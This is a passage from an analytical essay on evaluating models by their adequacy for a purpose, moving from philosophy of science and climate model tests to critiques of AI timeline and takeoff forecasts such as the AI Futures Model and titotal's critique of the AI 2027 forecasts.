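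A related complaint is that the standard suits applied work but not science in general, because scientists sometimes just want an accurate picture of something. Parker answers that accurate representation can itself be the purpose. An evaluator may also spend a long time measuring how well a model matches its target before asking what it could be used for. I think this reply succeeds, but it makes the two standards less distinct than they first seem, because accurate representation becomes one purpose among many.

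Parker's definitions can also count a model as inadequate because of its user's mistake. Suppose a ministry mistakes a timeline model's median date for the earliest possible date and prepares too late. The model was then inadequate for the ministry's purpose. This may seem to blame the model for the ministry's failure, but Parker replies that the verdict covers only that way of using the model, and that the same model may be adequate for a more careful user. The verdict is useful because people often want to know whether a model will do the job with the staff and methods they have. It does not mean that someone should change the model, since training the ministry's staff might be cheaper.

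The most troublesome objection to the standard is that evaluators will often lack the information they need to apply it. In a 2024 handbook chapter, Parker lists several obstacles to judging a model's quality, including scarce observations of the target and models whose workings are hard to follow. These obstacles also make accuracy hard to measure. Judging adequacy has an added difficulty, because large errors in one part of a model may be harmless if another part offsets them, so an evaluator often cannot check the parts one at a time.

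Parker advises looking for an easier purpose that is still of interest. If nobody can tell whether a climate model is adequate for predicting warming to within a stated margin, it may still be adequate for showing which changes are possible. The philosopher Joel Katzav recommends roughly this use. Where no such purpose exists, Parker regards the uncertainty as an unfortunate fact about what people know, not a fault in the standard.

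That seems right, but an easier purpose may not serve the user's decision. Moving to one resembles Tsang's suggestion that modellers might change a criterion their model could not meet. The move is harmless if the new purpose still serves the decision, as it might for the emergency-planning office. But the legislature needs a date, so it gains little from learning that the model is adequate for something else.

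### How likely is likely enough

To apply Parker's definition, someone has to choose what counts as "very likely" and how to describe the goal. Suppose that the surge passes the hazardous level in 2 of every 100 forecasts. A model that always predicted a safe level would be right 98% of the time, so anyone who set t at 95% would have to call it adequate for predicting correctly whether the surge will be hazardous, even though it would miss every flood. Parker uses a deliberately simple goal and notes that how to judge real, probabilistic forecasts is contested. A more careful goal would limit missed floods and false alarms separately, and setting those limits would require weighing drownings against needless evacuations.

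Philosophers disagree about whether such considerations belong in scientific judgement at all. Under the value-free ideal, scientists should assess a hypothesis only by indicators of truth. Lusk and Elliott find that both sides assume that if the goal of assessment is to evaluate truth alone, then only indicators of truth are relevant. Defenders of the ideal hold that truth is the only goal. Opponents reject the ideal, so they must hold that assessment has other goals as well. Lusk and Elliott think that adequacy for purpose lets opponents state those goals precisely.

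The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the more serious a mistake would be, the surer scientists need to be before they accept a hypothesis. One of his examples was the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. A sample that satisfies a maker of trouser belts may not satisfy a maker of seat belts. Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that a single verdict on a hypothesis cannot serve everyone. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child against polio and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey would need different verdicts on the same vaccine.

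Lusk and Elliott answer Jeffrey by separating two claims about the buckle hypothesis, that it is adequate for making trouser belts and that it is adequate for making seat belts. Each claim has its own conditions of success and its own t, so a scientist can accept one and reject the other without contradiction. The same approach suits a study of whether dioxins, a group of toxic by-products, cause cancer in laboratory animals. A company screening a process still under development can tolerate errors that a federal regulator could not, because a regulator who wrongly clears a chemical in wide use exposes the public to it.

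Lusk and Elliott expect critics to reply that the old problem remains, because the evidence for any claim of adequacy, however carefully worded, will be incomplete, and accepting the claim could still be a harmful mistake. They suggest that the wording of the claim, including its standard for "very likely", might account for some of these considerations, but they leave the question open. The wording probably cannot account for all of them. Writing t = 95% into the claim specifies how often the model must succeed, but not how sure an evaluator must be that it meets that standard. An evaluator who is 80% sure could report that figure and let the town, which will bear the consequences, weigh them and decide whether to rely on the model.

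Values can also be a reason to choose a less accurate tool. California tested a way of assessing chemical risks that was far faster than its standard method but produced slightly more false alarms and misses. Suppose 1,000 chemicals are on sale and 200 of them are harmful. If the fast method assesses all of them in a year and catches 94% of the harmful ones, 12 harmful chemicals stay on the market. If the standard method assesses only 100 in that time and catches 98% of the harmful ones among them, about 180 stay. Some philosophers describe choosing the fast method as letting practical values override truth. Lusk and Elliott prefer to say that effective regulation requires both accuracy and speed, each to the degree that the purpose demands, so neither overrides the other. Their description is clearer, but it assumes that people have agreed on the purpose. A chemical manufacturer may put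 more weight on false alarms than a family living next to the factory does, and the definition of adequacy does not resolve that disagreement.

### When builders and users are different people

The developers of the surge model know who will use it and for what, but often nobody knows this about a model. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose may not be a good tool for evaluation when the people who generate data are separate from the people who use them. The argument concerns data models, which are processed versions of data, such as a global temperature record that scientists assemble from many local ones.

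Wallis criticizes a view that Bokulich and Parker (2021) defend in *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*. They hold that people should judge data, like theoretical models, by their adequacy for particular purposes, and that the same data can serve several purposes. For example, the amount of water in a rain gauge depends on wind as well as rainfall, so one meteorologist may correct the reading for wind to estimate rainfall, while another could use it to learn about the wind.

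Wallis's example comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computer analysis of data about communities of microbes. The separation could cause trouble there because a laboratory that puts its data in a public archive cannot foresee every later use, so it cannot judge whether the data are adequate for all of them. Later users know their purpose but may not know how the laboratory collected and processed its samples. *A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse* (2025) reports a survey of over 700 microbiome researchers, many of whom had difficulty with metadata, the records that describe a dataset, and with processing other people's data.

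Bokulich and Parker stress that many datasets have a long history of reuse and correction, which bears on how to evaluate them. A laboratory that passed on a dataset's full history would enable users to judge the data. But the laboratory would still have to choose what to record, and the right choice depends partly on purposes that nobody has thought of yet.

The problem arises twice for AI forecasts. First, the AI Futures Project reused METR's time horizons, which are themselves a data model, for its own purpose. Such a user needs records like METR's warning about figures above 16 hours. Second, the forecasters publish their dates for anyone to read, including officials whose decisions and tolerance for error the forecasters do not know. Those officials may not know which parameters were educated guesses.

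Neither the forecasters nor the official can therefore fully judge alone whether the model is adequate. They could work it out together, as the Dutch modellers did when they set their conditions of adequacy with the people who had a stake in the delta. Forecasters who cannot meet their readers have some reason to aim for accuracy instead, because a more accurate model will probably serve more of the uses they failed to foresee.

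## How adequacy is tested before the outcome is known

Once forecasters and officials agree on a model's purpose, someone has to judge whether the model is adequate, usually long before the event it concerns. Parker describes four kinds of evidence: how modellers built the model, how its parts perform, how the whole model performs in a sample of its intended uses, and how it performs in other settings. Climate scientists have used most of them, which is why people so often treat climate models as the benchmark.

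### Four kinds of evidence

An evaluator can learn something from a model's construction before anyone runs it. If a laboratory wants to test a drug on mice, and the mice share the relevant biochemical pathways with humans and are easy to house, the evaluator can be more confident that the tests will show whether the drug works in humans. This support is modest, because the mice may differ from humans in some other way that matters. A missing part can be far more decisive evidence against a model, as in the climate models with a slab ocean.

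Evaluators can also test parts of a model separately. Engineers sometimes set a tolerance in advance, such as requiring one part's results for a variable to stay within 5% of the observed values. But errors can cancel, and known biases can be corrected after a run, as weather forecasters do. A failed component test therefore counts against the model only if the evaluator has reason to think that nothing compensates for the failure.

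A direct test checks how often the model succeeds in a sample of its intended uses. For a model that predicts the output of wind turbines, the evaluator compares its predictions with the power the turbines actually produced. The sample should resemble the conditions in which people will use the model, and it must be large. Suppose "very likely" means a 95% chance of success. A model below that standard would pass 59 independent tests in a row less than 5% of the time (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). Ten successes out of ten would be much weaker evidence, since a model that succeeds only 80% of the time would achieve this about once in nine attempts.

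A wind forecaster can collect 59 daily results in two months, but a model of a reactor leak has to be tested before any leak happens. The evaluator therefore checks how well it simulates the spread of other materials in other places. Good results there are only weak evidence if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills. Parker admits that it is often hard to tell how much a success in one setting should count in another. Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker (2020), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*, add that a wide range of successes gives some reason to think the equations capture the main processes. But even impressive successes may mean little for a purpose that depends on different processes or finer detail.

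### The Rhine delta model

Haasnoot, van Deursen and colleagues (2014) evaluated a Dutch water model without any direct test. In *Fit for purpose?*, they wanted to use this fast, simplified model to explore "adaptation pathways", which are sequences of policy actions for meeting stated objectives as the climate changes. They could not check whether the model ranked the pathways correctly, because most of the century they were planning for lay ahead and at most one of their climate scenarios will happen.

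Instead, they asked a series of yes-or-no questions that reflected the accuracy the decision required. One question tested the part of the model that distributes water through the delta. For past years with observations, did it put the water level in certain important lakes on the correct side of the threshold for significant damage? This question suits the purpose well because the calculated level could be several centimetres off and still pass, as long as it was on the correct side of that threshold.

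The modellers also changed features of the dikes in the model and checked whether experts and stakeholders found the resulting reductions in flood damage plausible. This is weaker evidence than the lake levels, because it compares the model with people's expectations rather than the delta itself. If the experts underestimated some effect of a rising sea, a model with the same mistake would have seemed plausible to them. The modellers' comparisons with more complex models have a similar weakness, since a simplified model can share their errors.

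The answers were all favourable, and Haasnoot and colleagues concluded that the model was fit for screening and ranking policies. They recommended using a complex model afterwards for more detailed information. The complex model can reveal that the fast model ranked a poor policy too high, but it may never be run on a good policy that the fast model screened out.

Parker notes that the modellers did not explain why these favourable answers were enough together. Nobody seems to have a formal explanation. In *Building Confidence in Climate Model Projections*, Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017) examine three common reasons for trusting a climate model: its fit with data, its agreement with other models, and its support from background knowledge. They find that even together these do not guarantee adequacy for long-term projections, though each can help support an argument for it.

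The odds formula for comparing two models also works for comparing the claims that a model is adequate and that it is inadequate. Suppose the evaluator starts with even odds, and an adequate model would pass each test 90% of the time and an inadequate one 60%. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so four passes raise them to about 5 to 1. But this assumes the tests are independent. If the same experts judged all four, a mistake they shared could get an inadequate model through every time, and the later passes would add very little evidence.

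### Old climate projections and what happened next

Climate modellers have published projections since about 1970, so there are now decades of observations against which to test the early ones. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global average surface temperature with observations from each projection's publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came earlier. They called a projection consistent with the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 met this standard, four showed too much warming and three too little.

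A projection can miss because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases, or because the modellers assumed emissions that did not happen. Hausfather and colleagues did not think that climate modellers should have to predict emissions, which depend on economic growth, technology and human behaviour. So they also compared the warming with the forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other human influences:

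implied TCR = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming at the time carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year for 70 years. A model's implied TCR is 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF, where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If a model projects 0.5 °C of warming while forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, its implied TCR is 1.85 °C, however fast the forcing rose. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

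The correction matters most for a 1988 projection by James Hansen's group at NASA, which featured prominently in testimony to Congress. The scenario that the group thought most plausible overstated later warming by about 54%. But forcing in that scenario also grew 27% faster than observed, largely because the group expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model still warmed roughly a fifth more per unit of forcing than the real climate did. Hausfather and colleagues found that this difference was within the margin of uncertainty.

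The correction lowered the scores of several models, which makes it less suspicious than one that could only help. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no change, the 1988 scenario improved from 0.48 to 0.79, but a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell fell from 0.91 to 0.41. The average over all the projections was 0.69 with or without the correction. Mitchell's model, like several others from the 1970s, assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, ignoring the heat that the ocean absorbs, so it responded too strongly. It also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. The two errors offset each other, much as errors apparently did in the Blue River Basin.

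RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded from the study that current models are probably getting things right "for mostly the right reasons". The corrected results support this, although less so for the 1970s models, some of which gave the right temperatures partly by luck. The results also cover only one variable. Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, had objected to confirming whole models in reply to the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who held that a good fit with data confirms climate models. The study supports the narrower claim that such models are adequate for estimating global warming under a given path of forcing. Anyone who used the 1988 scenario simply to learn how warm 2017 would be got a poor answer, whatever the cause of the error.

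### The models that ran too warm

Good results from one generation of models do not guarantee good results from the next. CMIP6 is the sixth phase of an international project in which modelling groups run the same experiments on their own climate models. By early 2020, 10 of its 29 models had a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) above 4.5 °C. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had judged that climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The high values were awkward because there were also reasons to trust the models. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a philosophy conference paper, recounts that they represented physical processes in sophisticated ways and did well on many tests, and that their developers thought them at least as good as earlier models.

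Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues (2020), in *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models*, tested the models against the warming trend since 1981. The cooling from aerosols, tiny particles that come largely from pollution, has hardly changed worldwide since about 1980, so this trend depends mainly on the response to greenhouse gases. The full record since 1850 would have been a weaker test, because aerosols have cooled the planet by an uncertain amount. A model that overstates both this cooling and the warming from greenhouse gases can still reach the right temperature today, but it shows too little warming before 1980 and too much after. Tokarska and colleagues give the British model UKESM1 and the American models E3SM1 and GFDL-CM4 as examples.

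Seven of the ten models with a sensitivity above 4.5 °C had a recent warming trend inconsistent with observations. Tokarska and colleagues concluded that such high sensitivities are unlikely, but did not rule them out. They also found that CMIP6 models with a faster recent trend tended to have a higher TCR (correlation 0.82), and that the trend also predicted future warming. In a high-emissions scenario, correcting the projections with the observed trend made the median warming by 2050 more than 16% lower.

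According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), a guest article by climate scientists, the very sensitive models that researchers had tested also had trouble simulating the last ice age. A separate review of past climates, modern observations and physical processes had narrowed the plausible range of sensitivity. The IPCC had usually given every model equal weight, a practice known as "model democracy". In its next report, it instead projected global temperature by combining the models with historical observations and the narrower range. Its projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the plain average of the models, depending on the scenario.

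Researchers kept using the hot models for some purposes. Carbon Brief gives the example of future drought in the American southwest, which is very uncertain but largely unrelated to a model's climate sensitivity, so a model that warms too fast may still be informative about it. Researchers can also examine such a model's climate when it reaches, for example, 2 °C of warming, whatever the year. This sets aside the model's error about timing, but a planner then needs another source for the date, and some effects may depend on how fast the warming came. Hot models are also useful for studying unlikely but very damaging outcomes, because high sensitivity remains possible. The conference paper presents this selective use as an example of judging models by adequacy for purpose, which seems right. The 1981 test was relevant to future warming because the same response to greenhouse gases drives both,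 but its relevance to rainfall is less clear.

### Explaining past warming and predicting local climate

Climate models are well suited to testing whether greenhouse gases caused most recent warming. Modellers run a model with all the known influences, then with only greenhouse gases, only aerosols, and only natural influences such as volcanoes and the sun. Tokarska and colleagues put the observed warming from 1981 to 2017 at about 0.19 °C per decade. They estimate that slow natural fluctuations in the Pacific and Atlantic each changed this rate by only about 0.01 or 0.02 °C per decade, in opposite directions. Aerosols had a cooling effect of about 0.01 °C per decade.

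An estimate can also be far off without changing the answer to this question. Suppose a model attributes 0.2 °C per decade to greenhouse gases. If the true figure were half that, greenhouse gases would still account for just over half of the observed trend, and "most" would still be the right answer. A model can therefore be adequate for this purpose even if it can't be trusted to give the exact contribution.

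A city deciding how large to build its storm drains has a much harder question. Its rainfall depends on winds, clouds and ocean currents that global models represent poorly at that scale. Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, notes that the models cannot resolve certain instabilities in ocean currents that affect regional rain and wind. Natural variability is also harder to separate from the effects of greenhouse gases in one region than across the globe. A model's good record on global temperature is therefore little reason to trust its projections of local rainfall. *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models*, a critique of the detailed projections the UK published in 2009, accepts that even rough knowledge may be enough to decide to cut emissions, since it may be reason enough to avoid the risk. But the city needs a figure for rainfall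 to size its drains.

### Probabilities or possibilities

Katzav doubts that evaluators can say how reliable climate predictions are. To know what a success or failure in one test implies for a prediction, scientists would need a way to work out the connection that doesn't rely on the models. But the models they are trying to assess are also their main tool for making quantitative judgements about the climate. Katzav therefore thinks that probabilities based on groups of models may be unreliable, and that nobody can say how unreliable.

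One example concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. Models from about 2010 could simulate its collapse this century only if modellers added about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of what caused past collapses. Scientists had no good way to work out how this flaw affected the models' other predictions. Many of the models shared the flaw, so their agreement that a collapse was unlikely was poor evidence.

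Katzav had already proposed in 2014 that evaluators should ask only whether a model's result is a real possibility, meaning roughly that nobody has good reason to think it could not happen. They might also rank some possibilities as more remote than others. Under this approach, agreement among models does not count as extra support, because a result is no more possible when ten models show it than when one does. Katzav also objects to giving the hot models less weight, because scientists already worry that the available models do not cover the extremes.

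The philosopher Corey Dethier replied in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* (2023) that possibilities may be preferable in some cases but cannot replace probabilities in general. He argues that simplification alone does not make a model unreliable, so critics have to show what is wrong in each case. He also thinks probabilities are better for describing extremes, about which Katzav's approach offers little information. Katzav answers that a low probability can mean very different things. Scientists can assign a low probability to a supervolcano erupting by 2100 because they know such eruptions are rare. They do not yet know whether collapsing ice cliffs in Antarctica can raise the sea substantially by then, so assigning the same low probability to that would hide their ignorance.

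Parker replies to the 2014 proposal that showing real possibilities is itself a purpose, so Katzav is asking whether models are adequate for it. This is convincing, and it makes the disagreement a practical one about which purposes the evidence can support. For global temperature, the tests against past warming seem strong enough to support more than a list of possibilities. Katzav's caution is more persuasive for the Atlantic circulation and regional rainfall. But possibilities alone may not help a planner choose. An engineer who learns that sea level could rise by either half a metre or two metres still has to decide how high to build the dike, and the extra money for a higher one may be money that could have protected another town.

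### What made these tests possible

Hausfather and colleagues could separate bad emissions assumptions from bad models because physicists know a good deal about how forcing relates to temperature. When forcing rises steadily, warming is roughly proportional to it. Hausfather and colleagues found that their method failed for another of Hansen's scenarios, in which forcing stopped rising after 2000. Tokarska and colleagues likewise needed a physical reason to expect past warming to correlate with future warming, since a correlation across a few dozen models could otherwise be a coincidence. No comparable law supports Kwa's equation for the automated share of AI research, so an evaluator who corrected its inputs would find the remaining error harder to interpret.

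Testing climate models also took a long time, because natural variability can hide a warming trend for years. Hausfather and colleagues left a 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of observations were too few to judge it. By comparison, METR's time horizon dates only from 2025. Hausfather and colleagues also had five separate records of global temperature, and estimates of the forcing that did not come from the models they were testing.

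Finally, many groups had built climate models. A single group with a sensitive model might have concluded that the planet was more sensitive than anyone had thought, but the spread across CMIP6 led researchers to ask which models were wrong. There were fewer independent attempts than models, because some groups share code and assumptions, and a flaw common to all the models would not show up as a disagreement. The decisive evidence against the hot models came from observations, which would have counted against them even if every group had built a hot model.

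## What AI timeline and takeoff models are made of

AI forecasters have no physical laws to build on, so they have had to decide what drives progress. Most start from computing power, which is easier to measure than ideas. Forecasters disagree about how much computing power a given ability requires and how much AI will speed up its own development.

### From the brain to the feedback loop

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a method known as biological anchors, which takes the human brain as a reference point. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI equivalent to the brain, then projected when somebody could afford it as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms improved. Her median date was around 2050.

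The first estimate is the weak point. Sarma and colleagues note that figures for the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, depending on what people count. Nobody has shown, moreover, that an AI matching the brain's computation would match its abilities. An error in this estimate matters less the faster effective compute grows. If effective compute doubles every two years, a requirement that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 (about ten doublings) moves the forecast date by about twenty years. At the 13-fold annual growth that Kwa assumed for early 2026, the same error moves it by less than three.

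Cotra left out the help that AI would give to AI researchers. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added it in 2023. He kept the brain-based requirement but divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. He then had to estimate how much more effective compute it takes to automate all the tasks than to automate 20% of them. In the model, research speeds up as AI takes over tasks, so effective compute grows faster.

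Under a wide range of assumptions, AI in this model goes from slightly speeding up research to replacing the researchers within a few years. But the size of the gap between 20% and 100% is itself an assumption, and setting it at a factor of 10 gives a much faster takeoff than setting it at 10,000. Sarma and colleagues think the model is useful mainly because it makes such assumptions explicit. They add that nobody has systematically replicated Cotra's model or Davidson's, or tried hard to break them.

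Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put the feedback loop inside a model of the whole economy. In *GATE* (2025), research improves hardware and software, AI takes over more work, and economic output grows. *GATE* also includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to build computing capacity and other capital very quickly. Users can change the main settings, such as how far AI can substitute for human workers and how efficient chips can ultimately become. METR points out that neither Kwa's model nor the AI Futures Model includes this economic feedback.

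### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project kept Davidson's feedback loop but stopped using the brain as a reference point, because it thinks tests of AI now provide better evidence. Its model has two main inputs, the computing power and the human research staff of a leading AI company. Fixed shares of the computing power go to training new systems, running experiments and running AI coders.

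Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do, f, on an S-shaped curve much like Kwa's. Human coders concentrate on the remaining tasks. If AI finishes its own share almost instantly, and extra work on one task cannot make up for too little on another, the speedup follows Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / (1 − f)

If a share f of coding tasks is automated, coding goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so automating half the tasks doubles the speed and automating 95% makes it twenty times as fast. Kwa uses this formula as it stands, while the AI Futures Project allows a little substitution between tasks.

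The two models differ more at the top of the curve. Kwa's automated share approaches 100% without ever reaching it. The AI Futures Project's curve has a default ceiling of 105%, so at some finite level of effective compute AI can do every coding task. The model can produce an Automated Coder only because the forecasters chose a ceiling above 100%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) defend this choice in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, arguing that with a ceiling of exactly 100% humans would always remain better at some important coding tasks, which they consider unrealistic. That is a reasonable view about the long run, but it doesn't help much in estimating how soon AI will be able to do every coding task, and Kwa calls the 105% figure "somewhat arbitrary".

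More coding labour speeds up research less than proportionally. The forecasters raise coding labour to the power of about 0.5, because coders working in parallel get in each other's way, so a hundred times the labour counts as about ten times. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and how much this limits them is very uncertain. The forecasters' 90% range for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour is 2 to about 200 times.

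The model then multiplies the rate of experiments by research taste. In the December 2025 version, a researcher better than 99.9% of colleagues got 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. As effective compute grows, AI's taste improves along the same scale, and the company replaces each researcher whom AI surpasses. This changes little at first, because AI replaces only the weakest researchers. Later the whole company relies on AI's taste, which continues to improve past the human range. The curve would give an AI nine standard deviations above the median, about three times as far out as the best humans, roughly 45 times the median researcher's value per experiment. The forecasters also set a limit that slows this rise, but nobody has observations from that far out.

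Research effort is the product of taste and the rate of experiments. More research effort improves the software, which raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

To predict when AC will arrive, the forecasters also need to estimate how much effective compute it requires, because nobody can observe that in advance. They originally did this by extending METR's time horizon trend until it reached the length they judged equivalent to AC. The time horizon isn't used after AC, when progress depends mainly on taste and computing power. A mistake about the time horizon therefore changes when the takeoff starts but has little direct effect on its speed.

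### When better software speeds up its own improvement

To describe how research raises productivity, economists often use an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Applied to software efficiency S and research effort R, it is

growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

where k is a constant. λ determines how much progress extra effort buys. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by about half, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. β determines how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better.

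Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in step with S. Putting R = c × S into the equation gives

growth rate of S = k × c^λ × S^(λ − β)

As the software improves, the growth rate rises if the ratio λ/β, usually written r, exceeds 1, and falls if r is less than 1.

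A small difference in r greatly changes how fast software improves. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If the first takes six months, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in 45 months. With β at 0.75 instead, r is 0.8, each doubling takes 11% longer than the last, and the same improvement takes 100 months.

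In the faster case, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 90 months, so it must fail before then. To avoid this, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* sets a limit on how efficient software can become. Returns to research get worse as software approaches the limit, and progress slows.

The evidence on r is thin. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* draws its best data from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play and how many tests they run. The estimate of r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so plausible values run from about 0.5 to 1.1. For each of four other kinds of software, including computer vision and linear programming, the researchers had only one average growth rate. The median estimates of r for these were above 1, but the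 data did not rule out values below 1. The paper concludes that these results are not strong evidence that software alone could keep accelerating.

The step from better software to more research effort is also doubtful, because it ignores experiments. If researchers need computing power for experiments, and better software does not reduce that need, then doubling the number of AI researchers does not double research effort. Kwa's parameters imply an exponent of 0.1 to 0.35 on research labour, with computing power contributing the rest, and a β of 0.3 to 1. If labour grew in proportion to software while computing power stayed fixed, growth would speed up only if the labour exponent exceeded β, which requires a labour exponent near the top of its range and a β near the bottom. Kwa still forecasts rapid automation, because computing power keeps growing in that model.

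The AI Futures Model uses the same growth law with λ set to 1, since R already includes the diminishing returns. Whether taste alone can keep accelerating progress depends on whether it improves fast enough, as effective compute grows, to outweigh β. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, taste improved fast enough in 38% of runs. In the median case, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. Takeoff could still be quick, because the company kept adding computing power. In August 2026 the forecasters also began to simulate the training of each new system, since a company gains nothing from a better training method until it has trained a system with it. This made takeoff somewhat slower.

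### What the forecasters measure and what they guess

The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The table covers several parameters that strongly affect the results, along with the growth of computing power.

| Quantity | What the number rests on | Values in use |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | Estimates of recent growth, and judgement for later years | 2.6-fold a year until 2029 in Kwa's model, then slower |
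| Present doubling time of the time horizon | METR's tests | 5.5 months in December 2025, cut to 4 or 4.5 by spring |
| Returns to software research | Records of one chess program, and single growth rates elsewhere | About 0.83 for chess, with medians above 1 elsewhere |
| Spread of research taste among humans | Judgement, with a survey of 12 people as a check | Best researchers at about 4 times the median |
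| Speed at which AI's taste improves | Speed at which AI passed through the human range on other measures | Forecasters' medians from 2.3 to 3 on a common scale |
| Time horizon that amounts to AC | Judgement | Kokotajlo's figure cut from three years to one |
| Change in doubling time as the horizon grows | Argument about what long tasks require | No change, or each doubling quicker than the last |

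Most of the measured quantities describe the present, and most of the guessed ones describe conditions that have not occurred yet. New data can quickly change even the measured ones. The AI Futures Project cut its estimate of the present doubling time in early 2026, after METR revised its tests and newer systems continued the fast trend.

Testing a model against past data normally exposes bad guesses. Kwa wanted to do this but thought it was probably not feasible, because the model mainly represents AI automating research, and AI did very little of that before 2025. The Arizona hydrologists, by contrast, had forty years of data on an aquifer that farmers were already pumping.

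### Two curves through the same measurements

The date of AC depends heavily on whether the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace. According to Kwa, changing the parameter that governs this in the AI Futures Model could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

Suppose the best AI has a time horizon of 10 hours and AC requires 2,000 hours, about one working year. That is a 200-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, AC arrives after 34 months. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is

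4.5 × (1 − 0.9^7.6) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 25 months

The steady and accelerating curves would be hard to tell apart early on. The first two doublings take 9 months on the steady curve and 8.6 on the accelerating one, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in METR's figures. Later the curves diverge, because infinitely many doublings on the accelerating curve take only 45 months in total, at which point the time horizon becomes infinite. The threshold for AC also matters much less on the accelerating curve, where raising it from 2,000 to 6,000 hours delays AC by three months, compared with seven on the steady curve.

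This was a central complaint in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. The critique was of an earlier model by the same forecasters, which accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. That model forecast a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to AC but somewhat more demanding.

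Titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's data on eleven AI systems. Both fitted closely and almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. Titotal also drew six curves and gave a plausible story for each, including reasons to ignore some of the data. Across these six curves, the arrival of superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

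Other objections concerned the curve the forecasters had used. In the original version they fixed the 10% reduction with no uncertainty, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. The curve also reached an infinite time horizon at a date that did not depend on the starting point, so an AI that started with a time horizon of one nanosecond would have got there just as soon. Titotal ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI research was going 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had put the gain from AI at between 3% and 30%. Titotal argued that with so few data points, adding parameters made the model more complicated without making it better.

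*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* accepts that many curves fit the data. It attributes the problem with the backward run largely to a bug, and fixing that bug moved the forecast date about nine months later. But it defends acceleration and says the forecast should have given it more weight. It argues that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length must have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. It also argues that very long tasks draw on the same general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that learns to handle thousand-year tasks has most of what it needs for two-thousand-year ones.

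The first argument depends on how a time horizon is defined. METR scores an AI on whether it succeeds, regardless of how well humans do, and humans also fail more often as tasks get longer. An AI could therefore beat humans at every length and still have a finite time horizon. Even if the conclusion is right, it shows only that the trend must accelerate eventually, not that acceleration starts now or that each doubling is 10% quicker than the last. The second argument doesn't show this either, because it is strongest for tasks far longer than the ones in the forecast.

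The two sides also disagreed about what such a model is for. Titotal objected most to people "basing life decisions" on what the critique calls shoddy toy models. The forecasters replied that nobody can avoid relying on some view of AI timelines. Someone who chooses law school, for example, spends years and a lot of money on a career that makes less sense if AI is about to transform the work. They think a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, and they compare their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan.

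That is a good reason to build models, but it does not show that this one was adequate for a given decision, because the best available tool may still not be good enough. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic reduced the model's probability of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The error would not have mattered to someone who only wanted to know whether to take the possibility seriously, but it would have misled someone who would enrol in law school at 30% but not at 55%.

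### Uplift and revenue as anchors

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were themselves unsure what time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways of estimating how much effective compute AC requires, one based on uplift and one on AI companies' revenue.

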